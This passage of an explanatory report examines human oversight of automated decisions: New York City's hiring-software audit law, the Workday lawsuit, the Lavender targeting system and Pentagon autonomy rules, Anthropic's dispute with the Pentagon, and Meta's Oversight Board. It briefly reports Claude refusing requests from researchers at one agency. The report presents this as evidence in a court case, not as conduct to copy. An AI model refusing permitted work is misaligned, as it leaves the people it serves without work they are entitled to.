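These measures could plausibly help, but there is much less evidence that they work than that ordinary review fails. The workshops explored what reviewers want from their software, which may differ from what would help them catch more errors. Some measures could also backfire. Training that makes reviewers more suspicious may raise f along with h, and at an error rate of 5 percent, each percentage point added to f cancels a 19-point gain in h.

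*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that organisations should continuously assess whether human control is effective, because oversight that fails could leave people worse off. Where a correct answer exists, they could mix cases they have already investigated thoroughly into a reviewer's normal work. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage to see whether security staff notice. A few hundred test cases would give usable estimates of h and f. To detect discrimination, the employer could send different reviewers the same application under different names and compare how often each version succeeds.

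## New York City's audit law for hiring software

Bias in hiring software is easier to find across many recommendations than in any single one. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have an outside auditor check for it. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes the law as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software.

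Being turned down for one job usually does less harm than losing a welfare benefit, because the applicant can apply elsewhere. But other employers that use the same software may reject the applicant too, and the law doesn't address this problem.

### Which tools the law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. It excludes ordinary software such as spreadsheets and junk-mail filters.

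The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, reads that phrase narrowly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer does the last of these if, for example, recruiters choose applicants to interview and the software then removes those it rates a poor fit. The law does not cover an employer that gives the software's score a weight of 30 percent, and experience and education 35 percent each.

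DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's guide for employers, adds that the law covers screening at any stage, not just the final decision. The law does not cover software that searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply.

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will be used and which qualifications it will assess. A general notice on the employer's careers page is enough. The employer doesn't have to offer a human review unless another law requires one, although some summaries of the law mention a right to opt out. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

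### What the impact ratio measures

The audit's main result is the impact ratio. DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) defines it as a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and the software advances 210 women and 300 men. The selection rates are 21 and 30 percent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

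American regulators usually treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as a reason to investigate. In the example, the software would have to advance 30 more women to reach 0.80. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 or 0.20 and keep using the tool, although it may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

Even a ratio of 0.80 can hide a large difference in rejection rates. If a tool advances 90 percent of men and 72 percent of women, the ratio is 0.80, but the tool rejects women 2.8 times as often as men. The audit also does not cover age or disability, and it can leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. In the published audits that *Null Compliance* examined, employers had omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups.

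The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool picks good candidates, since software that chose people at random would score close to 1.0. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose a test for this in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They built pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all the other's qualifications for the job and some more, and asked nine language models from 2024 and 2025 to choose. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better candidate 96 percent of the time, and the smaller and older models generally did worse. Because the pairs were artificial and had a clear right answer, doing well on them would not prove that a model can judge real applicants. A poor result would still be a strong reason not to use the model, but an employer could comply with Local Law 144 without running such a test.

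### What employers published

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. After checking what the students found and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published a report and 12 had published a notice.

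These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law, because an outsider can't tell why an employer has no report. The employer may not use hiring software, may have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or may be hiding a bad result. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. That share is high, since CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools* cites surveys in which more than 80 percent of American employers use AI in hiring. But much of that software may well fall outside the city's narrow definition. The sample also came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market.

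Employers choose which audits to publish, so the published results may look better than the full set. Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.80. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts, some of whom said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.80 before the students began their search.

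Selective publication could easily produce such a flattering record. Suppose auditors examine 100 tools and 50 fall below four-fifths. If all the employers with good results publish them but only two of the others do, the public sees 52 reports, and 96 percent of them show good results.

### The State Comptroller checks the city's work

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement and called the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 when they reviewed the same companies.

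Timko and Schmidt, who write for a consultancy that sells bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. Because these violations are only potential, and one company could account for several, they don't show that half of the companies broke the law. But DCWP had taken the 32 companies from published lists of employers that had posted audits, and so had at least tried to comply. The comparison doesn't cover the many employers that had posted nothing.

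The Comptroller's staff also called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. According to DLA Piper, DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when it reviewed the audits.

### Why so few problems came to light

Better-trained staff would have caught more of the 17, but the law's design makes most violations hard to find in the first place.

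Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Two companies can use identical software and reach opposite conclusions, depending on how much weight each says it gives the score. Groves and colleagues attribute the law's narrow definition of covered software partly to industry lobbying. *Null Compliance* recommends covering any system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer claims to use it. This would cover some harmless tools, but it would let an outsider determine whether an employer has to comply.

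An employer that knows it is covered may still prefer not to publish its audit results. Publishing a ratio of 0.70 breaks no rule in Local Law 144, but it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. The maximum fine for a single violation lasting all year is $547,500. If the employer puts its chance of paying that at one in a hundred, not publishing has an expected cost of about $5,500, far less than the cost of defending a lawsuit.

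DCWP mostly waits for complaints. Its guide asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, but applicants who received no notice, and so have the best grounds for complaint, are unlikely to know either. A rejected applicant may never learn that software was involved, unlike the claimants in Michigan, who eventually discovered what MiDAS had done when the state took their wages. *Null Compliance* says that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that DCWP could do so and rarely did.

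Finally, the employer or the vendor chooses and pays the auditor. DCWP disqualifies anyone who works for or has a financial interest in either company, or who helped develop the tool, but it keeps no list of approved auditors. An auditor who reports embarrassing ratios may not get next year's contract, a conflict of interest that also affects evaluators of frontier AI models. The formula leaves little room to manipulate the calculation, but the choice of data leaves more, since the employer may limit the audit to certain periods or regions as long as the summary explains why.

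Evidence from another field suggests that changing who pays the auditors would help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories hired their own auditors as usual. Others were randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund and whose readings the researchers spot-checked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. New York could similarly charge employers a fee and assign the auditors itself.

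### What can be said for the law

*Null Compliance* criticises the law severely but ends by defending it. To get an audit, an employer has to find out what its software does, record the results and discuss whether it needs the software. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. The law has also created a market for auditors and made some figures public for campaigners and lawyers to use.

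This seems right but incomplete. A law that reveals a few bad tools is better than none, but it is unclear whether applicants gain when an employer drops its software. The employer then goes back to human screeners, who may be worse, and no law requires it to audit them. Amsterdam knew that its caseworkers were biased only because it had tested them. *Null Compliance* suggests that employers should have to publish figures for the alternative too, which would let applicants compare the two.

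The changes promised for 2026 concern enforcement. They leave employers' discretion unchanged and do not add a pass mark. DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, consult the city's technologists and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. It refused to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations that no one has reported, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

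Since 1 January 2026, Illinois, by contrast, has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice that they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). A prohibition is stronger than a duty to publish audit results, but applicants who want to enforce it need the kind of data that an audit produces. A state could give applicants both by combining the prohibition with an audit requirement.

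New York's law also relied on the threat of federal enforcement to make employers care about a low ratio, but that threat has weakened. As lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* point out, President Trump issued an order in 2025 against federal use of the disparate impact theory, under which an employer can be liable for unequal results without intending to discriminate. Private plaintiffs can still use the theory.

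### When many employers use one vendor

Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 0.1 percent. If all ten use one system with the same settings, it rejects the same half every time, so 50 percent of applicants are rejected everywhere. If eight of the ten share a system and the other two decide independently, the figure is 12.5 percent.

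An impact ratio cannot show this, because it describes one tool or one employer at a time. For the tool with a ratio of 0.70, the table shows how many women and men get at least one interview.

| | Women | Men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying to one employer | 21% | 30% | 0.70 |
| Applying to ten employers that decide independently | 91% | 97% | 0.93 |
| Applying to ten employers that share one system | 21% | 30% | 0.70 |

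Each employer's audit would be the same in the last two rows, even though further applications make up for most of the bias when employers decide independently and are useless when they share a system.

Real employers fall between these extremes. Even without software, they agree about some applicants, and rightly, since every hospital will reject a surgeon without a medical degree. The concern is that they will share mistakes. If ten independent employers each wrongly reject one in ten qualified applicants, practically nobody is wrongly rejected by all of them. If all ten use one system with the same error rate, a tenth of qualified applicants are shut out everywhere. The philosophers Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that a single arbitrary rejection may wrong nobody, but that a system wrongs people when it arbitrarily excludes them from a whole range of opportunities.

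Most research on correlated rejection uses models or benchmark data, not hiring records. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues trained models on standard fairness datasets and found that models with the same training data concentrated bad outcomes on the same people. Two vendors that share training data could therefore reject the same applicants even if their products differ. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues examined commercial systems that classify text, images and speech. Some inputs were misclassified by every available system, and when one system improved, it did so mostly on inputs that another system already classified correctly.

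Sharing an algorithm can also hurt employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that a group of employers can end up with worse hires this way, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own judgement. When employers share a ranking, a second employer loses the chance to recognise a good candidate whom the first undervalued. No single employer has a reason to give up the more accurate tool, so the market will not necessarily correct the problem.

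The ten-employer example overlooks the fact that a shared system doesn't reduce the number of jobs. If ten employers all want the same people, most of the employers will fail to hire them and will have to move down their lists. Peng and Garg model this effect in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024). They find that sharing an algorithm leads to less suitable hires overall but gets more applicants their first choice of job, and that whether a particular applicant gains or loses depends partly on how employers value her. So the 50 percent figure overstates how many people would stay unemployed. It is more realistic when software removes people below a fixed cut-off, because an employer that never sees an applicant cannot move down the list to her.

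### Mobley v. Workday

The main American lawsuit over hiring software depends on how far employers share one system. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has disabilities, sued the software company Workday in 2023. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports his claim that employers using Workday's tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sometimes within hours. He and other applicants allege that the tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability, but the New York audit would not measure discrimination by age or disability.

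Workday argued that it was not the employer, but Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let the case proceed in 2024. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that she dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination and held that Workday was not an employment agency but could count as an employer for the purposes of the case. Local Law 144, by contrast, puts every duty on the employer, not the vendor. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so.

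In her latest substantive ruling, on 22 June 2026, the judge mostly rejected Workday's attempt to remove recent additions to the lawsuit, CNA reports. She allowed people outside California to rely on that state's law, because they allege that Workday acted unlawfully from its headquarters there. She also allowed the plaintiffs to argue that the software uses gaps in work history as a proxy for disability. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not added it properly. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

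In September, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action, which could cover millions of applicants. They contend that Workday applied the same screening technology across its customers, so one trial could determine whether the technology has unequal effects. Hoff (2026), in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*, reports that they also argue the case is too expensive and complex for individual lawsuits to be realistic.

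Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group as well. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes the company describing itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The lawsuit concerns three features: one compares a résumé's skills with the job's, another rates how well an application fits, and the third searches for past applicants. Workday says that two companies built them using different data, that each customer decides whether and how to use them, and that most customers never used the skills comparison. It also says that nobody has shown that its tools assessed most of the applications at issue. It maintains that its technology considers only qualifications, that it tests its products for bias, and that customers keep full control of hiring.

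The last point is a weak defence if recruiters follow the software's advice as closely as Wilson's participants did. The point about settings is stronger, because if customers configure the tools differently, their rejections are less correlated than in the ten-employer example and one verdict could not fairly cover them all.

The same argument would weaken many New York audits, however. DCWP lets employers who use the same tool pool their data for a single audit. Suppose that, of ten employers of equal size, nine select 30 percent of both women and men, and the tenth selects 15 percent of women and 30 percent of men. The pooled ratio is 0.95, which is close to parity, while the tenth employer's own ratio is 0.50. A pooled audit reveals less about any one employer when settings vary more.

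Lin had not decided either request by mid-November 2026, and she plans to hold a hearing on class certification in March 2027. If she breaks up the age group, its 15,000 members could still sue Workday individually. Each would need to obtain the company's data and pay experts to analyse it, all over jobs they might not have got anyway.

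## Human judgement in military targeting

When an army kills someone by mistake, that person has no recourse, whereas a job applicant wrongly rejected by software can apply elsewhere or sue. The public may never learn that the killing was a mistake, because the army usually holds the only record of why it chose the target.

The law of war lets soldiers attack fighters and military objects but not civilians. Soldiers must do what is feasible to verify their targets, and call off an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. A false positive is an attack on someone who is not a lawful target, while a false negative leaves a fighter free to kill others. Even a correct identification can lead to innocent deaths, because a bomb that kills a fighter at home may also kill his children.

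### Where a person can stand

A targeting support system sorts intelligence, such as phone records and drone video, and suggests people or places to attack, but it doesn't fire anything. An autonomous weapon both chooses a target and attacks it.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 classifies autonomous weapons by what a person still has to do. The table follows the explanation of these categories in the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) and adds a row for targeting support.

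| The person's role | Who or what picks the target | When the person can prevent a mistake | Category in the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting | The person | Before the attack | Semi-autonomous (human in the loop) |
| Approving | Software suggests, the person accepts | Before the attack | No category of its own |
| Supervising | The weapon | During the attack | Human-supervised (human on the loop) |
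| Activating | The weapon | Before switching it on | Autonomous (human out of the loop) |

An officer who accepts a computer's suggestion has presumably "selected" the target. The strike would then count as semi-autonomous however little she checked.

### Lavender

The best-known account of officers approving a computer's suggestions is Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that a system called Lavender marked people in Gaza as suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Nover's *Israel’s lethal AI* puts the number of potential targets at 37,000. According to The Conversation, a second system suggested buildings to bomb, and a third, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when someone on Lavender's list went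 home, often to his family.

Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and didn't require them to find out why the system had marked someone or look at the underlying intelligence. In the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, one source calls the officers a "rubber stamp" and says they usually spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure it was a man. The army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

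Abraham reports that this figure came from the army's own check of several hundred randomly chosen targets. It is the share of flags that were wrong, and it does not measure how many militants the list missed. If it held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. An officer who confirmed only that the target was a man could not have caught any case in which Lavender wrongly marked a man.

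At 20 seconds each, one officer working forty-hour weeks could approve all 37,000 names in just over five weeks. About thirty officers could have spent ten minutes on each name and finished in the same time. A modern army could probably spare that many, so if the sources are right, the 20-second review was a choice about how much checking each life deserved.

The threshold rule gives some idea of the trade-off the army was accepting. Approving everyone on a list that is 90 percent correct makes sense only if killing the wrong person is less than nine times as bad as leaving a militant alive. For criminal trials, which concern imprisonment more often than death, Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

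Even this leaves out the bystanders. Abraham's sources said the army was willing to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Suppose 100 strikes kill 90 militants and 10 civilians marked by mistake, and each strike also kills two bystanders. The system's error rate is 10 percent, but 70 percent of the dead are civilians. If the system made no errors, 67 percent still would be. As in the Dutch childcare benefits case, the policy for acting on a flag can do far more damage than errors in the flags.

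The Israeli military disputes much of this. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military says the output is only advisory and people still make the key decisions. The military told the Guardian that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Both accounts put an officer in charge of the decision but differ on how much the officer did. Records of how long officers spent on each name and how many names they refused would largely settle the matter, but outsiders don't have them.

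### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Someone must assess the surroundings, decide to deploy the weapon and judge that its use will comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. After that, the weapon may pick its own targets. The Congressional Research Service stresses that the directive does not require manual control or a person in the loop. The directive therefore permits autonomous weapons, although senior officials must review most of them before development and again before use.

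The word "appropriate" sensibly allows for differences between situations. A ship's crew under missile attack has seconds to react and probably no civilians nearby, so it can reasonably leave more to the weapon than soldiers in a city can. But an officer can't tell from the word whether 20 seconds is enough, and the department that wants to use the weapon also decides what is appropriate. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the American military says humans make the final decisions, which is much the same assurance that Israel's military gives.

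The present version of the directive dates from January 2023, and the Congressional Research Service treated it as current in April 2026. In July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still argued for updating the directive's definitions, because people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The department can rewrite the directive itself, as long as it tells the congressional defence committees within 30 days.

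The Pentagon has growing reasons to want more autonomy. On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The command is still only a proposal, with a target date of October 2027 (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). Two months after the announcement, the project's leaders issued further deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

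### The Red Cross and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty much stricter than the directive. Since 2021 it has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that attack people and those whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand and predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the type of target and on the area and length of an operation. It would allow their use only where civilians are absent and a person can step in and switch the weapon off. These rules would not obviously cover Lavender, because an officer approved each attack.

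States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block a result. Austria and many other countries want binding rules, while Russia and the United States have argued that existing law is enough. In February 2026, the Holy See renewed its call for a moratorium in a statement that Hanson Bridgett's *Amicus Brief (Catholic Theologians)* (2026) cites.

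The opponents are isolated in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto but resolutions aren't binding. In December 2024, 166 states voted for further talks and three voted against. A committee voted on a similar resolution in November 2025, with 156 in favour and five against, and this time the United States joined the opponents. The convention's members had given their expert group until a review conference in November 2026 to work out the elements of an agreement. But a treaty without the countries that build most of these weapons would have limited effect.

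### The argument from accountability

The argument from accountability is that a person must make the decision to kill because somebody has to answer for it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the classic version in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that learns from experience and deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. Its programmers could not foresee what it would learn, and may have warned the army of this. The commander sent it into battle but didn't choose this target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that nobody is responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. He thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so it would be wrong for armies to use such weapons.

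The weakest step in Sparrow's argument is the claim that a commander cannot fairly be blamed for what an autonomous weapon does. An artillery officer who shells a town is responsible for the civilians he kills, even if he did not target them, because he knowingly took the risk. A commander who releases a weapon that misidentifies one target in ten also takes a risk. Sparrow replies that the more autonomous a machine is, the less fair it is to blame the commander for its actions. This is convincing when nobody can predict what the machine will do, but much less so when the army has measured its failure rate.

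In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven ask what it would take for people to stay responsible. They propose two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. If they want to spare civilians, its behaviour should change when a civilian is present.
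- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. A well-tested missile defence at sea could meet both without one.

Lavender, as the sources describe it, would fail the tracking condition even with an officer in the loop. It matters morally if a man has only a loose connection to a militant group, but neither the software nor an officer with 20 seconds to decide would respond to that. Tracing looks easier to satisfy, and there was no responsibility gap in Sparrow's sense, because the commanders who authorised the list knew its error rate. But people are held to account for a death only if someone asks them to answer for it, and the sources said that after strikes on junior militants the army skipped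 its usual checks, which could have revealed whom it had killed.

The opposite danger is that the operator becomes what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Like the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, the operator takes the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it. An officer who approves Lavender's targets could easily end up in this position, because her name is on the approval even though her superiors chose the software, the pace and the number of civilian deaths they would tolerate.

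Accountability requires that the person who approves an attack can examine the reasons for it, rather than just sign off at the end of the process, and that investigators can trace a mistake up to whoever set the policy.

### The case for autonomous weapons

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that machines could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until its target is confirmed. It doesn't panic or take revenge, and it can combine information from several sensors faster than a person can. Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which fewer than half of soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat civilians with dignity and respect. On his argument, robots should be compared with those troops rather than with an ideally careful officer.

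Nobody can approve each shot fast enough to stop a volley of missiles, and a remotely piloted drone becomes useless when the enemy jams its radio link. The Straits Times reports an estimate that drones cause about 70 percent of Russian casualties in Ukraine, so a side whose drones keep working under jamming would have a large advantage.

If a weapon made half as many mistakes as soldiers do, that would be a serious problem for the argument from accountability. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues suggests that adding a person to a system that outperforms people tends to make its decisions worse, so requiring human approval could lead to more civilian deaths. It would be hard to justify those deaths to the victims' families on the grounds that a court could then hold someone responsible.

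But Arkin was describing what machines might achieve, and he has supported a moratorium until research shows they can. An army may also use the gain in speed to attack more people, as Lavender's users reportedly did, instead of checking each one more carefully. An army that halves its error rate but attacks four times as many targets kills twice as many people by mistake.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

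In 2026 the question of which military uses of AI are acceptable reached the American courts. Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, was allowed to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, conduct offensive cyber operations and collect certain kinds of intelligence. It was not allowed to use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans.

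In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), listed intelligence analysis and simulation among the work Claude already did for the department. He added that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's models were not reliable enough to power them.

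The threshold rule can be applied to a single model. Suppose Claude mistakes civilian lorries for military ones in 2 percent of cases. An analyst who reads its summary can check it against the photographs and correct the mistake, whereas a weapon that acts on the same output destroys the lorry.

Anthropic worried that surveillance with Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. Better models would weaken the case against autonomous weapons but strengthen the case against surveillance. Neither restriction seems to rule out a list like Lavender's if an officer approves each name.

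The Pentagon replied that it could not let a supplier restrict lawful operations. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that its concerns were "understandable" but that no vendor would "hold any veto power". Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic had wanted the department to call it in real time for an exception to either restriction. If that is accurate, the Pentagon had a good objection, since a commander under fire can't wait for a company to answer the phone. But Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a deployed model, so it depended on the department to keep its word.

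The two sides may have disagreed less about how AI would be used than about who would decide. Fox News quotes a Pentagon spokesman saying that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". But "human involvement" is loose enough that it arguably includes a commander who switches on a weapon and lets it choose its targets.

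On 27 February, after Anthropic refused a final demand, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might compromise military systems, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. According to Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, the formal letter was narrower and covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes.

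| | Federal court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage a system | Any person who may manipulate a product |
| Must the motive be hostile? | Yes | No |
| Free speech and due process claims | Upheld | Rejected |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two judges to one |

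Rita Lin, the California judge, who is also hearing the Workday case, found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. She found no evidence in the record that the company would sabotage its model. The day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract. Lin also noted that the department could still choose another supplier.

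The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, did not find that Anthropic had bad motives. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as accepting the company's "noble intentions". He reasoned that a company manipulates how a model functions when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought it reasonable to fear deaths if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. Lin had given that incident little weight because the agency was using the commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that this statute also requires malicious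 intent.

Katsas's reading seems too broad as a general rule. Every developer trains its models to refuse something, so under that reading almost any safeguard could make its developer a supply-chain risk. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials made a similar point in October.

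Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has, since 2018, reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that federal contractors who rely on Claude face legal risk despite the California ruling.

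### Who should draw the line

A developer knows best how its model fails, and it may decline to sell a product for a job that the product can't do. But its line covers only its own product. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, so one company's refusal may simply send the work to a competitor with a less reliable model. The public also cannot vote Anthropic's managers out if they draw the line badly. (How the company governs itself is a separate question.)

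The government has a better claim to decide how to fight. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it may not supply technology a mission depends on while keeping control over lawful uses. This argument is persuasive for individual operations but less so for whole categories of weapon, because "all lawful uses" protects people only as well as the law does, and the Pentagon wrote the main American rule on autonomous weapons for itself.

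A legislature seems the best body to set those outer limits, since it answers to voters and doesn't fight the war. But it is slow and cannot judge each new model, so it would still need evidence from developers and independent testers. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has not legislated on the military's use of AI models or their reliability. Congress does require yearly reports, until 2029, on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. It could turn the directive into law, which would stop the department from loosening it alone, or refuse to fund particular uses. It could also specify what an officer must check before approving a target suggested by software, which the directive leaves open.

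## Meta's Oversight Board

Anthropic insisted on deciding for itself which military uses of Claude to refuse, but Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has given some of its power to outsiders. Since 2020, a group of experts called the Oversight Board has been able to overrule Meta on whether a post stays up.

Meta makes a false positive when it removes a post that its rules allow, and a false negative when it leaves a harmful post up. Losing a post usually matters much less than losing a benefit. But users who repeatedly break the rules collect "strikes", and Meta can eventually stop them from posting at all.

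### How the Board works

The five-year report *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* traces the Board's origins to a crisis of trust in Facebook in 2018. The company had let outsiders obtain millions of users' data in the Cambridge Analytica scandal and failed to deal with hate speech during the Rohingya genocide in Myanmar.

Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust and cannot take back money it has paid in. The company chose the first four co-chairs, then selected the other founding members with them. Under its charter, the Board now proposes its own new members and the trustees appoint them. Meta cannot dismiss members for decisions it dislikes, as the co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues point out in *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* The Board had 20 members in July 2026.

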